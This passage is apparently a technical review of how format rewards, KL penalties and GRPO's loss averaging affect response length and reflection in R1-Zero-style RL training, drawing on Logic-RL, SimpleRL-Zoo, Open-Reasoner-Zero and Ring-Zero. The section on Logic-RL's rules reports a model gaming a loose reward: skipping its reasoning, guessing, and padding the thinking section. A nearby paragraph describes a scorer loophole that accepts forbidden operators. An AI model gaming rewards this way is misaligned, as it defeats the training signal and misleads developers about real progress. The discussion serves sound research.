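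The weight of format relative to accuracy matters more than the size of the rewards, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Logic-RL has the largest penalties, but format counts for less in it than in SimpleRL-Zoo's format test. DeepSeek's reward weights format and accuracy equally, and its relative weight is also 1 if the scoring program ignores answers outside the tags. Its possible totals are then 2, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as SimpleRL-Zoo's 1, 0 and −1.

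In the code that CSDN reprints, TinyZero gives partial credit of 0.1 even for an empty pair of answer tags on the last line of the response. The program doesn't check whether the response closed its "think" section. But a correct equation scores 0 if the model starts a new line after the closing answer tag, because the last line then contains no answer.

Other Countdown projects have adopted these values. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses 1, 0.1 and 0 by default, and they are described there as the standard convention. *getting cot to emerge on toy tasks* (2026) applies the same scheme to counting characters.

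### How a format penalty can discourage correct answers

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a mathematics problem. One has a correct boxed answer, two have correct unboxed answers, three have wrong boxed answers, and two have wrong unboxed answers. If a boxed answer scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and any unboxed answer scores −1, the mean reward is −0.375. A correct unboxed answer is then 0.625 below the mean, and a wrong boxed answer is 0.375 above it.

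The table shows the advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The last column uses Open-Reasoner-Zero's rule that only a correct answer in the right place scores 1, although that project trains with PPO.

| Rollouts | With the −1 penalty | Correctness alone | Correct and in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, boxed | +1.98 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| 2 correct, not boxed | −0.90 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
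| 3 wrong, boxed | +0.54 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| 2 wrong, not boxed | −0.90 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

With the penalty, training makes the wrong boxed answers more likely and two of the three correct answers less likely. Scoring on correctness alone has the opposite effect on both. Open-Reasoner-Zero's rule also makes the correct answers without a box less likely, but the effect is weaker, and it never reinforces a wrong answer.

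The same conflict can affect reflection. Let rollouts with a check follow the layout with probability $q_a$ and be correct with probability $a$, and let the other rollouts do so with probabilities $q_b$ and $b$. If a response's layout doesn't depend on whether its answer is correct, and $w$ is the relative weight of the format, training favours checking when

$$q_a(a+w) > q_b(b+w)$$

Suppose checking raises accuracy from 30% to 50%, and responses without a check follow the layout 60% of the time. With $w=0$, training favours checking if responses with a check follow the layout more than 36% of the time. The threshold rises to about 40% with TinyZero's weight, 50% with Logic-RL's and 52% with the −1 penalty. If responses with a check followed the layout only 45% of the time, Logic-RL's weight and the −1 penalty would both discourage checking despite the gain in accuracy.

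Such a drop is plausible because a response with several attempts is longer and more likely to reach the length limit before the final answer. But none of these projects reports how often responses with and without checks follow the format.

### SimpleRL-Zoo's format test

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with and without the −1 penalty. With the penalty, Llama's responses quickly became longer but no more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter.

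Llama's failure to learn is consistent with the worked example. If only one of eight early responses contains a box, and its answer is wrong, that response still gets an advantage of +2.65. A single correct answer would get the same advantage if the team scored only correctness. The model can therefore learn to box its answers long before it learns to answer correctly. Two of Taveekitworachai and colleagues' smaller models failed in a similar way.

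It is less clear why Llama's responses grew. Rambling may have given it more chances to produce a boxed answer, or the model may have started repeating itself after training broke down. Zeng and colleagues write that rigid format rewards often cause "overthinking", but for this test they plotted only accuracy and average length, not how often the model checked its work.

The prompt may also have contributed to the instability. For Llama, the main runs used the simple prompt, which does not mention a box. Zeng and colleagues do not say which prompt they used for the format test. If they kept the simple one, the penalty enforced a rule that the prompt did not state. If they used the complex one only in the run with the penalty, the change of prompt could have caused some of the instability.

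Qwen's decline is harder to explain, because a penalty for missing boxes has little effect once nearly every response includes a box. The penalty could still affect responses that reach the length limit before the box. In a group with four correct answers, three wrong answers and one response cut off by the limit, rewarding only correctness gives the wrong answers and the unfinished response an advantage of −1 each. Adding the penalty lowers the unfinished response's advantage to −1.98 and raises that of each wrong answer to −0.54.

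Training would then discourage unfinished attempts much more than short wrong answers, which could help explain the shorter responses. This is a guess, because Zeng and colleagues do not report the truncation rate for this run.

### The shortcuts that Logic-RL's rules target

Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from watching their model exploit looser rules. In early versions of Logic-RL, it found several ways to collect rewards without the intended reasoning:

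- It skipped the thinking section and answered directly.
- It put its reasoning inside the answer tags.
- It guessed repeatedly without reasoning properly.
- It added irrelevant text to the answer.
- It repeated the question or wrote a placeholder in the thinking section.
- It gave an answer and then returned to thinking.

It also sometimes gave correct answers in a form the scoring program could not extract, which is more a formatting failure than a shortcut.

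Guessing can work on small puzzles. A puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers, so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time. Even under Logic-RL's final rules, a random guess in the right layout scores −0.06 points on average, far more than the −3 for a careful solution in the wrong layout. The format reward therefore cannot stop guessing unless the program also detects missing reasoning.

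Xie and colleagues tightened the format rules step by step. Each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order, the thinking section must contain genuine reasoning, and the program must be able to extract the conclusion. The team enforces the layout with regular expressions, which match patterns in text. These can check the number and order of tags, but they cannot detect genuine reasoning, and the team does not explain how it enforces that requirement.

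The rule that each tag can appear only once also restricts one kind of reflection. If the model notices a mistake after answering and backtracks by reopening the thinking section, the response scores −3 even if the second answer is right. The model can still check its work freely before it answers, so the rule may make it reflect earlier instead of less. In SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Mistral-Small-24B, the few genuine uses of "wait" all came after the final answer. Such a rule would discourage them if they led to a second answer.

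A format reward shapes only the parts of the response that the reward program checks. Logic-RL's trained model sometimes switched to Chinese in the thinking section and then gave its final answer in English. Xie and colleagues suspect that the format reward is why it answered in English.

They call the final reward "nearly unhackable", but they report no run without the format score. Their observations show that loose rules led the model to take shortcuts, but not that a format score of ±1 was necessary or that the stricter rules caused more reflection. They leave open whether an unconstrained format would work better.

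Tencent Technical Engineering's rerun of Logic-RL suggests that models learn the required format much more easily than they learn to solve the puzzles. In the first stage, apparently on puzzles with three characters, format errors fell sharply while about 60–70% of answers were still wrong. An early rise in total reward may therefore mostly reflect the model learning where to put its tags.

### Learning the format without a format reward

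Open-Reasoner-Zero shows that some models need no separate reward for following a format. Hu and colleagues found that the share of responses in the required format rose rapidly early in training. The template had already made well-formatted responses likely before RL.

With this reward, the model learns the format only from responses that are also correct. This works well if such responses are common. A model that follows the format half the time and solves 40% of the problems scores 1 on about 20% of its rollouts, but a model that follows it 5% of the time and solves 10% of the problems scores 1 on only 0.5%. Even with Open-Reasoner-Zero's 64 rollouts per problem, the second model would earn a reward on only about 27% of problems, and with eight rollouts on about 4%.

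The curve published by Hu and colleagues supports the claim that Qwen2.5 models can learn this format from a correctness reward with this template. They draw a broader conclusion, that a simple reward is optimal because it leaves no room for reward hacking. They mention that complicated rewards were unnecessary in preliminary experiments but do not publish a matched run with a format reward.

A simple reward can also have loopholes that removing the format reward would not close. TinyZero's scoring program accepts any combination of digits, brackets and arithmetic symbols, including `**`, Python's symbol for powers. Given the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 13, it would accept `2**3 + 5`, although the prompt allows only the four basic operations.

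### Why the results differ

The experiments apply format rules to models in very different situations, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The table compares the experiments, with a dash where a value is not listed.

| Run | Starting model | Prompt | Layout at the start | Weight of format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Not named; usual prompt does not mention the box | Seldom followed | 1.00 | Collapse |
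| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | Base | Not named; usual prompt requests the box | Mostly followed | 1.00 | Later loss of accuracy and length |
| SimpleRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | Requests the box | — | 0.33 | Higher accuracy |
| Logic-RL | Instruction-tuned | Describes the tags | — | 0.71 | Higher accuracy, longer responses |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | Describes the tags, opens the thinking section | Mostly followed | 0 | Higher accuracy, longer responses |

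A format penalty does the most harm when a model often solves problems but rarely follows the layout, because many correct responses lose their reward. If half of all responses follow the layout, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both formatted and unformatted responses. If 99% follow it, only about 8% of groups are mixed, and the penalty doesn't change the advantages in the rest.

Logic-RL started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and its prompt specified the required tags. Llama-3.1-8B was a base model, and its prompt may not have mentioned the box. Llama's starting point is therefore the most likely reason for the collapse.

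The team's earlier experiment also shows that a −1 penalty does not always cause failure. When Tencent Technical Engineering reran it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six benchmarks rose from about 33.7% to 55.7% by step 100. Wrong boxed answers received −0.5 in that experiment, so the layout alone was worth half a point instead of a full point. The lower weight may have helped, but the model and the algorithm also differed from those in the later test.

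A model can reason well and still have trouble following a format. Tencent Technical Engineering also tested OpenR1, a replication that gives one point for matching a strict pattern of tags and one for a correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning struggled with the required format. A heavy format penalty could therefore reduce the reward for useful reasoning when a model already reasons at length but has learned a different layout.

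Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, so these differences do not explain its decline in SimpleRL-Zoo's test. Repeating the run would show whether the penalty consistently causes the decline, and lowering the penalty while keeping the prompt fixed would show how much its size matters.

### When the format is too loose

*Ring-Zero* reports the opposite problem, a format rule that was too easy to satisfy. The team trained its 104-billion-parameter model with two versions of the rule. The loose version required only a thinking section and allowed any text after it. The strict version also required answer tags, with nothing after the closing tag.

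With the loose rule, response length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The team read the responses and found that the model gave an answer and then kept generating garbled text without stopping. With the strict rule, only responses that ended properly earned any credit, and the uncontrolled growth disappeared. The team used the strict rule in all its later training.

Under the loose rule, a correct response earned the same reward whether it stopped after the answer or continued with garbled text up to the length limit. The first-stage loss, which favours long correct responses, could also have encouraged the extra text. The strict rule added both the answer tags and the requirement to stop, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change, although the requirement to stop addresses the problem more directly.

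A software error can produce similar growth in response length without any change in the model's reasoning. CSDN's walkthrough describes a mismatch between two settings for Qwen2.5-3B's end-of-response token. Unless the user corrects it, the software does not detect the end of the response, and the model keeps writing end markers until it reaches the length limit. TinyZero's program can still find the answer on the last line and give full credit, so the error does not show up in the reward or the accuracy.

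Response length therefore rose under a strict rule in Llama's case and under a loose rule in *Ring-Zero*'s, without better answers in either case. Requiring the model to stop after the answer removes text that cannot affect the answer, whereas requiring a box can take the reward away from a correct solution.

### Whether format rewards change reflection

None of these tests counted reflection in runs that differed only in format reward. Zeng and colleagues compared accuracy and response length, and used GPT-4o to label reflection only in their main runs. The *Ring-Zero* team compared reward and length. Xie and colleagues counted words such as "check" and "verify" only in training with their format score, while the runs in which Hu and colleagues counted reflection keywords had no format reward.

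The missing measurement matters because a format reward could increase or decrease reflection. A rule that prevents the model from skipping its reasoning gives it more opportunity to check its work, but a penalty that falls mostly on long or unfinished responses could make such checks rarer, even if accuracy hardly changed.

A suitable experiment would vary only the weight of the format reward, keeping the starting model, template and answer reward fixed. Researchers would run this comparison on two models, one that usually follows the format and one that seldom does. They would label reflection in all responses, including those that break the format rule, because excluding them could hide reflection that the penalty discourages. They would also remove the tags before a judge labels the responses, so that formatting could not influence the labels.

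## Penalties for moving away from the base model (KL penalties)

A KL penalty, like a format reward, competes with the reward for a correct answer. It penalizes the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the base model. A base model that almost never checks its work must change these probabilities to check it often, so a strong penalty could limit reflection. Open-Reasoner-Zero uses no penalty, Logic-RL and SimpleRL-Zoo use small ones, and responses grew longer in all three projects.

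KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At each point in a response, the current model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ both assign a probability to every possible next token $v$. The divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

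The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference model gives "wait" a probability of 1% at some point in the text, and training raises this to 20% while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The divergence there is 0.43 nats. Training software usually estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone. In this example, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is +3.0 when the trained model writes "wait" and −0.21 when it writes anything else, which averages to 0.43 over many samples.

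The KL penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a reward model scores each response. The reward model is a second network that learns from people's judgments which responses they prefer. Liu and colleagues explain that it learns from responses written by the reference model and may be inaccurate for very different ones. Without a penalty, the trained model can drift towards responses that score well but people would dislike.

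Penalties in preference training can be much larger than those in the replications. The open-instruct training library now uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05, 50 times the value in Logic-RL. Earlier, the first team to apply preference training to language models chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the coefficient to reach it, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

A program that compares an answer with the correct one stays accurate however much the model's writing changes. Liu and colleagues therefore set the KL coefficient to zero, which also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. By their argument, the original reason for the penalty no longer applies, but a penalty can also keep training stable.

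### Penalising the reward or the loss

The same coefficient can have very different effects, depending on where the penalty enters the calculation. In the older method, the software subtracts it from the reward of each rollout:

$$R_i = r_i - \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the original reward, $\beta$ is the coefficient and $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$. The penalty adds up over the response. With a coefficient of 0.001 and an average of 0.1 nats per token, the penalty for a 4,000-token response is 0.4, so a correct answer receives 0.6 instead of 1. A correct response of 1,000 tokens receives 0.9.

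GRPO can magnify this difference. Suppose all eight rollouts on a problem are correct, and four have 1,000 tokens while the other four have 4,000. Without a penalty, all their advantages are zero. With the penalty in the reward, the short rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones get −1.

GRPO's own design puts the penalty in the loss instead, and Logic-RL and SimpleRL-Zoo do the same. For each sampled token, the software computes

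$$k_t = \rho_t - \log \rho_t - 1, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}$$

Xie and colleagues prefer this estimate because it is never negative, whereas the plain logarithm can be. Its derivative with respect to the log of the token's current probability is $1-\rho_t$, so the push against the token is $\beta(1-\rho_t)$. If the probability of "wait" has risen from 1% to 20%, $\rho_t$ is 0.05, and with $\beta = 0.001$ the push is 0.00095. The push never exceeds 0.001, however common the word becomes.

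The reward's push on the same token equals the advantage, which is often around 1 for a single rollout but smaller on average because some retries fail. When retries are rare, the average advantage is about the gain in accuracy from retrying, divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards. Retries become more common as long as this average is larger than the push from the penalty.

The table shows how much a rare retry has to improve accuracy before training favours it, assuming that the retry adds 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each and that $\sigma$ is 0.5.

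| Coefficient | Gain needed with the penalty in the reward | Gain needed with the penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 percentage point | 0.005 points |
| 0.001 | 10 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.05 | More than 100 points, so impossible | 2.5 points |

The gap is so large because a KL term in the reward penalizes the decision to retry for all the text that follows. A KL term in the loss acts on each token separately, so later tokens don't add to the penalty on that decision. The figure of 0.1 nats is only an illustration. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero in either position.

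*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) analyses the two methods mathematically. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives, on average, the correct gradient for an objective that combines reward and KL divergence. Putting GRPO's estimate in the loss gives a biased gradient, even though the estimate itself is correct on average. This gradient resembles that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the trained model gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss has, on average, the same effect as having no penalty.

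A penalty in the loss can therefore also protect reflection. If training makes a token less likely than it was under the reference model, $\rho_t$ is above 1 and the penalty pushes the token's probability back up. If the base model already checks its work, this would help preserve that behavior.

### Whether a penalty weakens the decision to revise

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that links KL penalties directly to reflection. It treats a response as a series of attempts. A "sampling policy" writes each attempt, and a "decision policy" then decides whether to stop or try again, although a single network produces both.

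An outcome reward applies equally to an attempt and the decision that follows it, because the same advantage multiplies every token in the response. A KL penalty in the reward falls mostly on the attempt, since an attempt with several hundred tokens adds several hundred terms to the penalty, while the decision adds one. Zhao and colleagues call this "unbalanced gradient attribution" and estimate that the immediate penalty is 100 to 500 times as large for an attempt as for a decision.

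They draw two conclusions from this that are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they call the decision policy "underoptimized", which suggests that the penalty harms reflection. In the main text, however, they say the penalty holds back the sampling policy, while the decision policy keeps receiving a learning signal with very little constraint. The model would then learn when to revise more easily than it would learn better ways of solving the problem.

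The derivation fits the second conclusion better, with one qualification. A penalty in the reward can discourage revision because the penalty on the next attempt counts against the choice to try again.

Their worked example shows how much the coefficient matters. A model answers 7 × 8 incorrectly, tries again and gets it right. The reward pushes the parameter that controls retrying up by 0.099, and the penalty pushes it down by 0.079, cancelling about four-fifths of the benefit. But the calculation leaves out the coefficient, which is the same as setting it to 1. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would cancel less than 0.1% of the benefit. Even if each attempt were 500 tokens long instead of 8, it would cancel only about 4%.

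#### The multiplication tests

Zhao and colleagues tested their theory on multiplication with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one with GRPO and fine-tuned the other on worked solutions that included errors and corrections. Both learned from products of four- and five-digit numbers. They then tested both on three-digit numbers multiplied by numbers with three to nine digits, using 100 problems of each size.

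| Digits | Fine-tuned on corrections | Trained with RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 9 | 0% | 34% |

To find out why, the team estimated how often each model's first attempt was right and how often the model accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They recognised a rejection by phrases such as "Let me recompute" followed by a new attempt. Both models nearly always accepted right answers. On the larger problems, the RL-trained model still rejected about 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the fine-tuned model rejected almost none.

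Rejecting wrong answers can help a lot even when first attempts are poor. Suppose a model gets 20% of its attempts right, accepts every right answer, and rejects half of the wrong ones. If it retries until it accepts an answer, its final accuracy is $0.2/(1-0.8\times0.5)$, or 33%.

These tests are good evidence that RL can teach a model when to revise. They provide little evidence about KL penalties, because Zhao and colleagues compared RL with fine-tuning and never varied the penalty. The researchers argue by analogy that fine-tuning resembles a KL penalty with no reward to counter it, but fine-tuning differs from RL in many other ways, including who wrote the solutions.

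The RL run had a KL penalty in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001. The model still learned to reject wrong answers, so a penalty of this size does not prevent a model from learning to revise. The theorem concerns a penalty in the reward, which the experiment did not include.

### Training with and without a penalty

Open-Reasoner-Zero compares the two placements most directly. Hu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The run with neither had the highest average score on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its responses also lengthened the most. Hu and colleagues report that both penalties slowed training.

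They do not give the coefficients, so the result is hard to apply to other projects. A coefficient of 0.05 could slow training noticeably even if one of 0.001 made no difference. Slower growth also does not imply a lower limit, since a run with a penalty might reach the same length and accuracy later.

They ran a second test on a Llama-3.1 instruction-tuned model after fine-tuning it on STILL-2, a dataset for training models to reason at length. The best and most stable run had no penalty in the loss and $\lambda = 1$, the PPO setting that lets credit for the final answer reach the earliest tokens. This agrees with the first test, but the team varied $\lambda$ as well as the penalty. They also mention that a penalty in the reward significantly affected the model's reasoning ability in early experiments. That fits the table above, where a penalty in the reward counts far more heavily against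 long responses.

A smaller comparison by inclusionAI, the organisation behind the AReaL training system, found no clear advantage for either choice after 150 steps of zero RL on Qwen2.5-7B.

| KL coefficient | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9% | 16.8% | 51.1% |
| 0.001 | 76.3% | 13.3% | 53.7% |

The run with the penalty did better on two of the three tests. The difference on AIME is only about one problem. Training for 150 steps may also have been too short for the penalty to matter.

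A KL penalty can affect response length and quality differently. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) applies the same kind of training to machine translation. In its runs without a penalty, response length fell at first, then fluctuated and drifted upwards. Most of the improvement in translation came before about step 400, when responses had not yet grown much. The penalty therefore limited length but had little effect on quality. Translation may need less reasoning than mathematics, so the extra text may have helped less.

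#### Reflection under small penalties

None of these comparisons counted reflection. The remaining evidence comes from individual runs in which reflection increased despite a penalty in the loss.

In Logic-RL, responses grew longer and contained more reflective words under a KL coefficient of 0.001. Zeng and colleagues used the same coefficient, the larger of their two, for Mistral-Small-24B, which showed the most dramatic rise in reflection among their models. Even if GPT-4o overcounted reflection there, the penalty clearly did not keep the model's behaviour close to the base model's.

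Removing the KL penalty does not guarantee more reflection. In Kou and colleagues' two GRPO runs from OLMo-3, "wait" was slightly more common with the small penalty than without one. This fits the idea that a penalty in the loss preserves existing behavior, but the evidence is limited to one word in one pair of runs.

A KL penalty in the loss with a coefficient of 0.001 or less probably matters little for reflection. It may slow growth in response length, but the reward for even a slightly useful retry is much stronger. A penalty in the reward is more likely to suppress reflection, because the penalty on a long second attempt can exceed the reward it gains. Coefficients as large as those in preference training are also more likely to suppress reflection.

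### Why some long runs keep a penalty

The strongest argument for a penalty is that it can stop training from breaking down. *Ring-Zero* used a penalty of 0.0001 in the loss during the first stage of training and tested its effect on the 104-billion-parameter model. The reward kept improving with the penalty, but without it the model's token choices lost nearly all their variety and the reward eventually crashed.

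The cause was partly a software problem. One program generated the responses and another computed the updates, and they assigned slightly different probabilities to the same token because of small differences in arithmetic. Without the penalty, this gap kept growing. The training method made the problem worse by giving unlikely tokens up to five times the normal weight in an update.

A breakdown of this kind would also end any growth in reflection, because nearly identical rollouts leave no rare retries to reinforce.

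One possible reason such a small coefficient can prevent this is that the reward's average push fades as the model becomes certain of a token, because the rollouts no longer contain alternatives to compare. The penalty's average push does not fade in the same way. With GRPO's estimate, it is proportional to the difference between the token's current and reference probabilities. If the model is certain of a token to which the reference model gives only 60%, the penalty keeps pushing towards the alternatives.

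*Ring-Zero* also updated the reference model every 400 steps, as DeepSeek did, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from the base model without limiting how far it could drift. Responses kept getting longer during this stage.

The team dropped the KL penalty in the second stage. Before that stage, they fine-tuned the original base model on shortened solutions from the first-stage model, which also reduced the gap between the two models. They argue that a penalty would then have restricted exploration for no benefit. During the second stage, the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 87.3% to 91.6%. Removing the penalty may have contributed, but the team changed the loss formula at the same time.

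Another small penalty had a similar effect in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about space from visual input. The paper reports that runs without a penalty collapsed easily and that a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. It suggests that the nature of the task may be responsible.

Open-Reasoner-Zero stayed stable without a penalty, probably because of other parts of its recipe. It updates the model once per batch of responses, so every update uses responses from the current model. *Ring-Zero* at first split each batch of 512 into groups of 32, so most updates used responses from a slightly older version of the model. Open-Reasoner-Zero also has a critic, which *Ring-Zero* lacks. In the conference version of their paper, Hu and colleagues report that the critic learned to assign low value to repetitive text, which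 made training more stable.

A KL penalty may not keep a long run stable if the mismatch between the program that generates responses and the program that computes updates remains. In a separate *Ring-Zero* test, training collapsed within about 800 steps when the update used only probabilities from the generating program. Training stayed stable when the current model's probabilities came from the program that computed the updates. All these runs probably had the usual first-stage penalty, and if so, the penalty alone did not prevent the collapse. OLMo-3 RL-Zero, which has its own correction for this mismatch, trained for more than 1,900 steps with no KL penalty.

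## Loss formulas, length limits and sampling

The way training software handles length can also make responses longer. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but its loss formula divides by the number of tokens, so responses with the same reward but different lengths can get very different updates. Length limits and sampling settings also affect length by changing which long responses earn a reward. In all these cases, responses can get longer without the model checking its work more often.

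### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO's original formula averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group. Leaving out clipping, each token in response $i$ gets a push of

$$\frac{A_i}{G\,L_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage, $L_i$ is the length in tokens and $G$ is the number of rollouts. Since $G$ is the same for the whole group, only the first two matter here. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.5. If one has 200 tokens, training pushes each of them down by 0.0025. If the other has 2,000 tokens, the push is only 0.00025 per token. Liu and colleagues call this a length bias. Among wrong responses, it favours long ones. Among correct responses, it favours short ones, whose tokens get a larger push upwards.

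If a response already contains a fatal error, it fails whether the model stops at 200 tokens or rambles on to 2,000. An unbiased update would favor neither length, but GRPO's formula discourages the short response ten times as strongly as the long one. The same applies when the model adds length by writing "wait" and beginning another hopeless attempt. The bias could therefore raise reflection counts along with length, without making the model better at correcting errors.

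The advantages in a group sum to zero, which limits the length bias. If long and short responses to a problem are correct equally often, the preference for short correct responses cancels the preference for long wrong ones. The bias lengthens wrong responses only when something in the problem or the text so far distinguishes them from correct ones.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. With 64 rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.12 if one is correct and 0.5 if half are, so the division magnifies the advantages on the harder problem four times as much. The team derives its formula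 from the standard policy gradient, which doesn't divide by each response's own length or by the standard deviation. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing these two divisions makes the update noisier.

Liu and colleagues compared the two formulas on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH problems, the R1 template and a reward based only on correctness. Under both, reward and response length rose together at first. When the rise in reward slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower.

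A second comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which could give the impression that the model had learned to write long chains of thought. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. Both comparisons changed two terms at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the length term, and neither measured reflection.

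It is unclear how much the bias contributed to DeepSeek's own result. In Liu and colleagues' tests, wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 1.65 times as long for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If the bias had caused most of the growth in response length, wrong answers should have lengthened faster than correct ones. But these figures exclude truncated responses, and that exclusion could hide some of the effect. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote much longer wrong answers than correct ones when trained with GRPO's averaging.

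#### The same bias in PPO code

PPO's published formula sums the token losses without dividing by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open PPO implementations they checked, including those of Open-Reasoner-Zero and the SimpleRL team's January 2025 experiment. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so the division does no harm.

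The bias may be weaker in PPO if the critic is accurate. Once a response has clearly gone wrong, Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic should predict a reward of zero, so the advantage is close to zero and dividing it by the length changes little.

SimpleRL-Zoo provides the best evidence that growth in response length does not depend on this bias. Zeng and colleagues removed the division by length, and responses still grew notably in nine of their ten models. They write that the corrected formula was already the default for GRPO in verl, the training library they adapted. However, Liu and colleagues list verl's PPO code among the biased implementations.

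### Averaging per response or per token

The table shows three ways to combine token losses. Researchers often call the last two "token-level" because both treat all tokens in a group alike.

| Method | Push on each token | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Average per response | Advantage divided by the length of its own response | Original GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL (January 2025), *Ring-Zero*'s second stage |
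| Average per token | Advantage divided by the total number of tokens in the group | SimpleRL-Zoo |
| Sum, or division by a constant | Advantage, scaled equally for all responses | Dr. GRPO, *Ring-Zero*'s first stage |

*Ring-Zero* used the choice of loss formula to control response length. The base model's responses were short, so the first stage used a token-level loss to lengthen them. The second stage switched to per-response averaging to stop them from growing without limit. In a separate test on the 104-billion-parameter model, the token-level loss lengthened responses considerably, while per-response averaging kept their length flat.

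This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that responses grew less when they removed the division by response length. One explanation is that the division weakens what the model learns from long responses, whether good or bad. Suppose most responses have 500 tokens, and a rare retry produces one with 2,000. A token-level loss would affect such retries about four times as strongly as per-response averaging, reinforcing them if they tend to succeed and suppressing them if they tend to fail.

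Long reasoning probably helped *Ring-Zero*'s much larger model more often than it helped Qwen2.5-1.5B. Testing this explanation would require comparing the success rates of long and short responses to the same problems in both setups.

As a side effect, averaging per token gives longer responses more total weight. If a group contains four correct responses of 500 tokens and four wrong ones of 1,500, the wrong ones supply three quarters of the tokens and therefore three quarters of the weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging over the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately, then weighting each side by its number of responses. It also compares the two standard methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, using two training sets. Neither method was better every time, and peak accuracy differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though the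 same choice had a large effect on length in *Ring-Zero*.

#### How clipping changes the balance

Two algorithms that both divide by response length can still change it in opposite directions. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, separately with GRPO and GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With all other settings equal, responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

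Their explanation is that the updates from correct and wrong responses roughly balance under GRPO, whereas GSPO's clipping discards more of the wrong ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and the formula favours the short ones among them. Whether responses became shorter or longer also depended on the training problems. GSPO shortened responses on a broad collection of visual science questions, but lengthened them when the team added mathematics problems that required more complex reasoning.

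*Ring-Zero* compared algorithms and also found that responses grew little under GSPO. DAPO and CISPO, which give unlikely tokens more influence than GRPO does, lengthened responses faster but made training less stable.

### Length inertia and length limits

*Ring-Zero* uses the term "length inertia" for continued growth in response length that the model doesn't need. Responses kept getting longer even for questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt. The paper also compares limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per response. With the higher limit, the average response was nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally higher.

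The team's explanation is that the token-level loss gives more credit to long responses, so the model learns to treat length as a safe way to collect reward. But a longer response earns no extra reward, and a question that every rollout answers correctly produces no reward-driven update under GRPO. It seems more likely that the model learns to write long responses because they help on hard problems, and that its responses to easy problems also get longer because the same weights produce them. Selection could also explain part of the trend, since the model answers more hard questions at the first attempt as it improves, and these need longer solutions. Tracking a fixed set of easy questions would avoid this problem.

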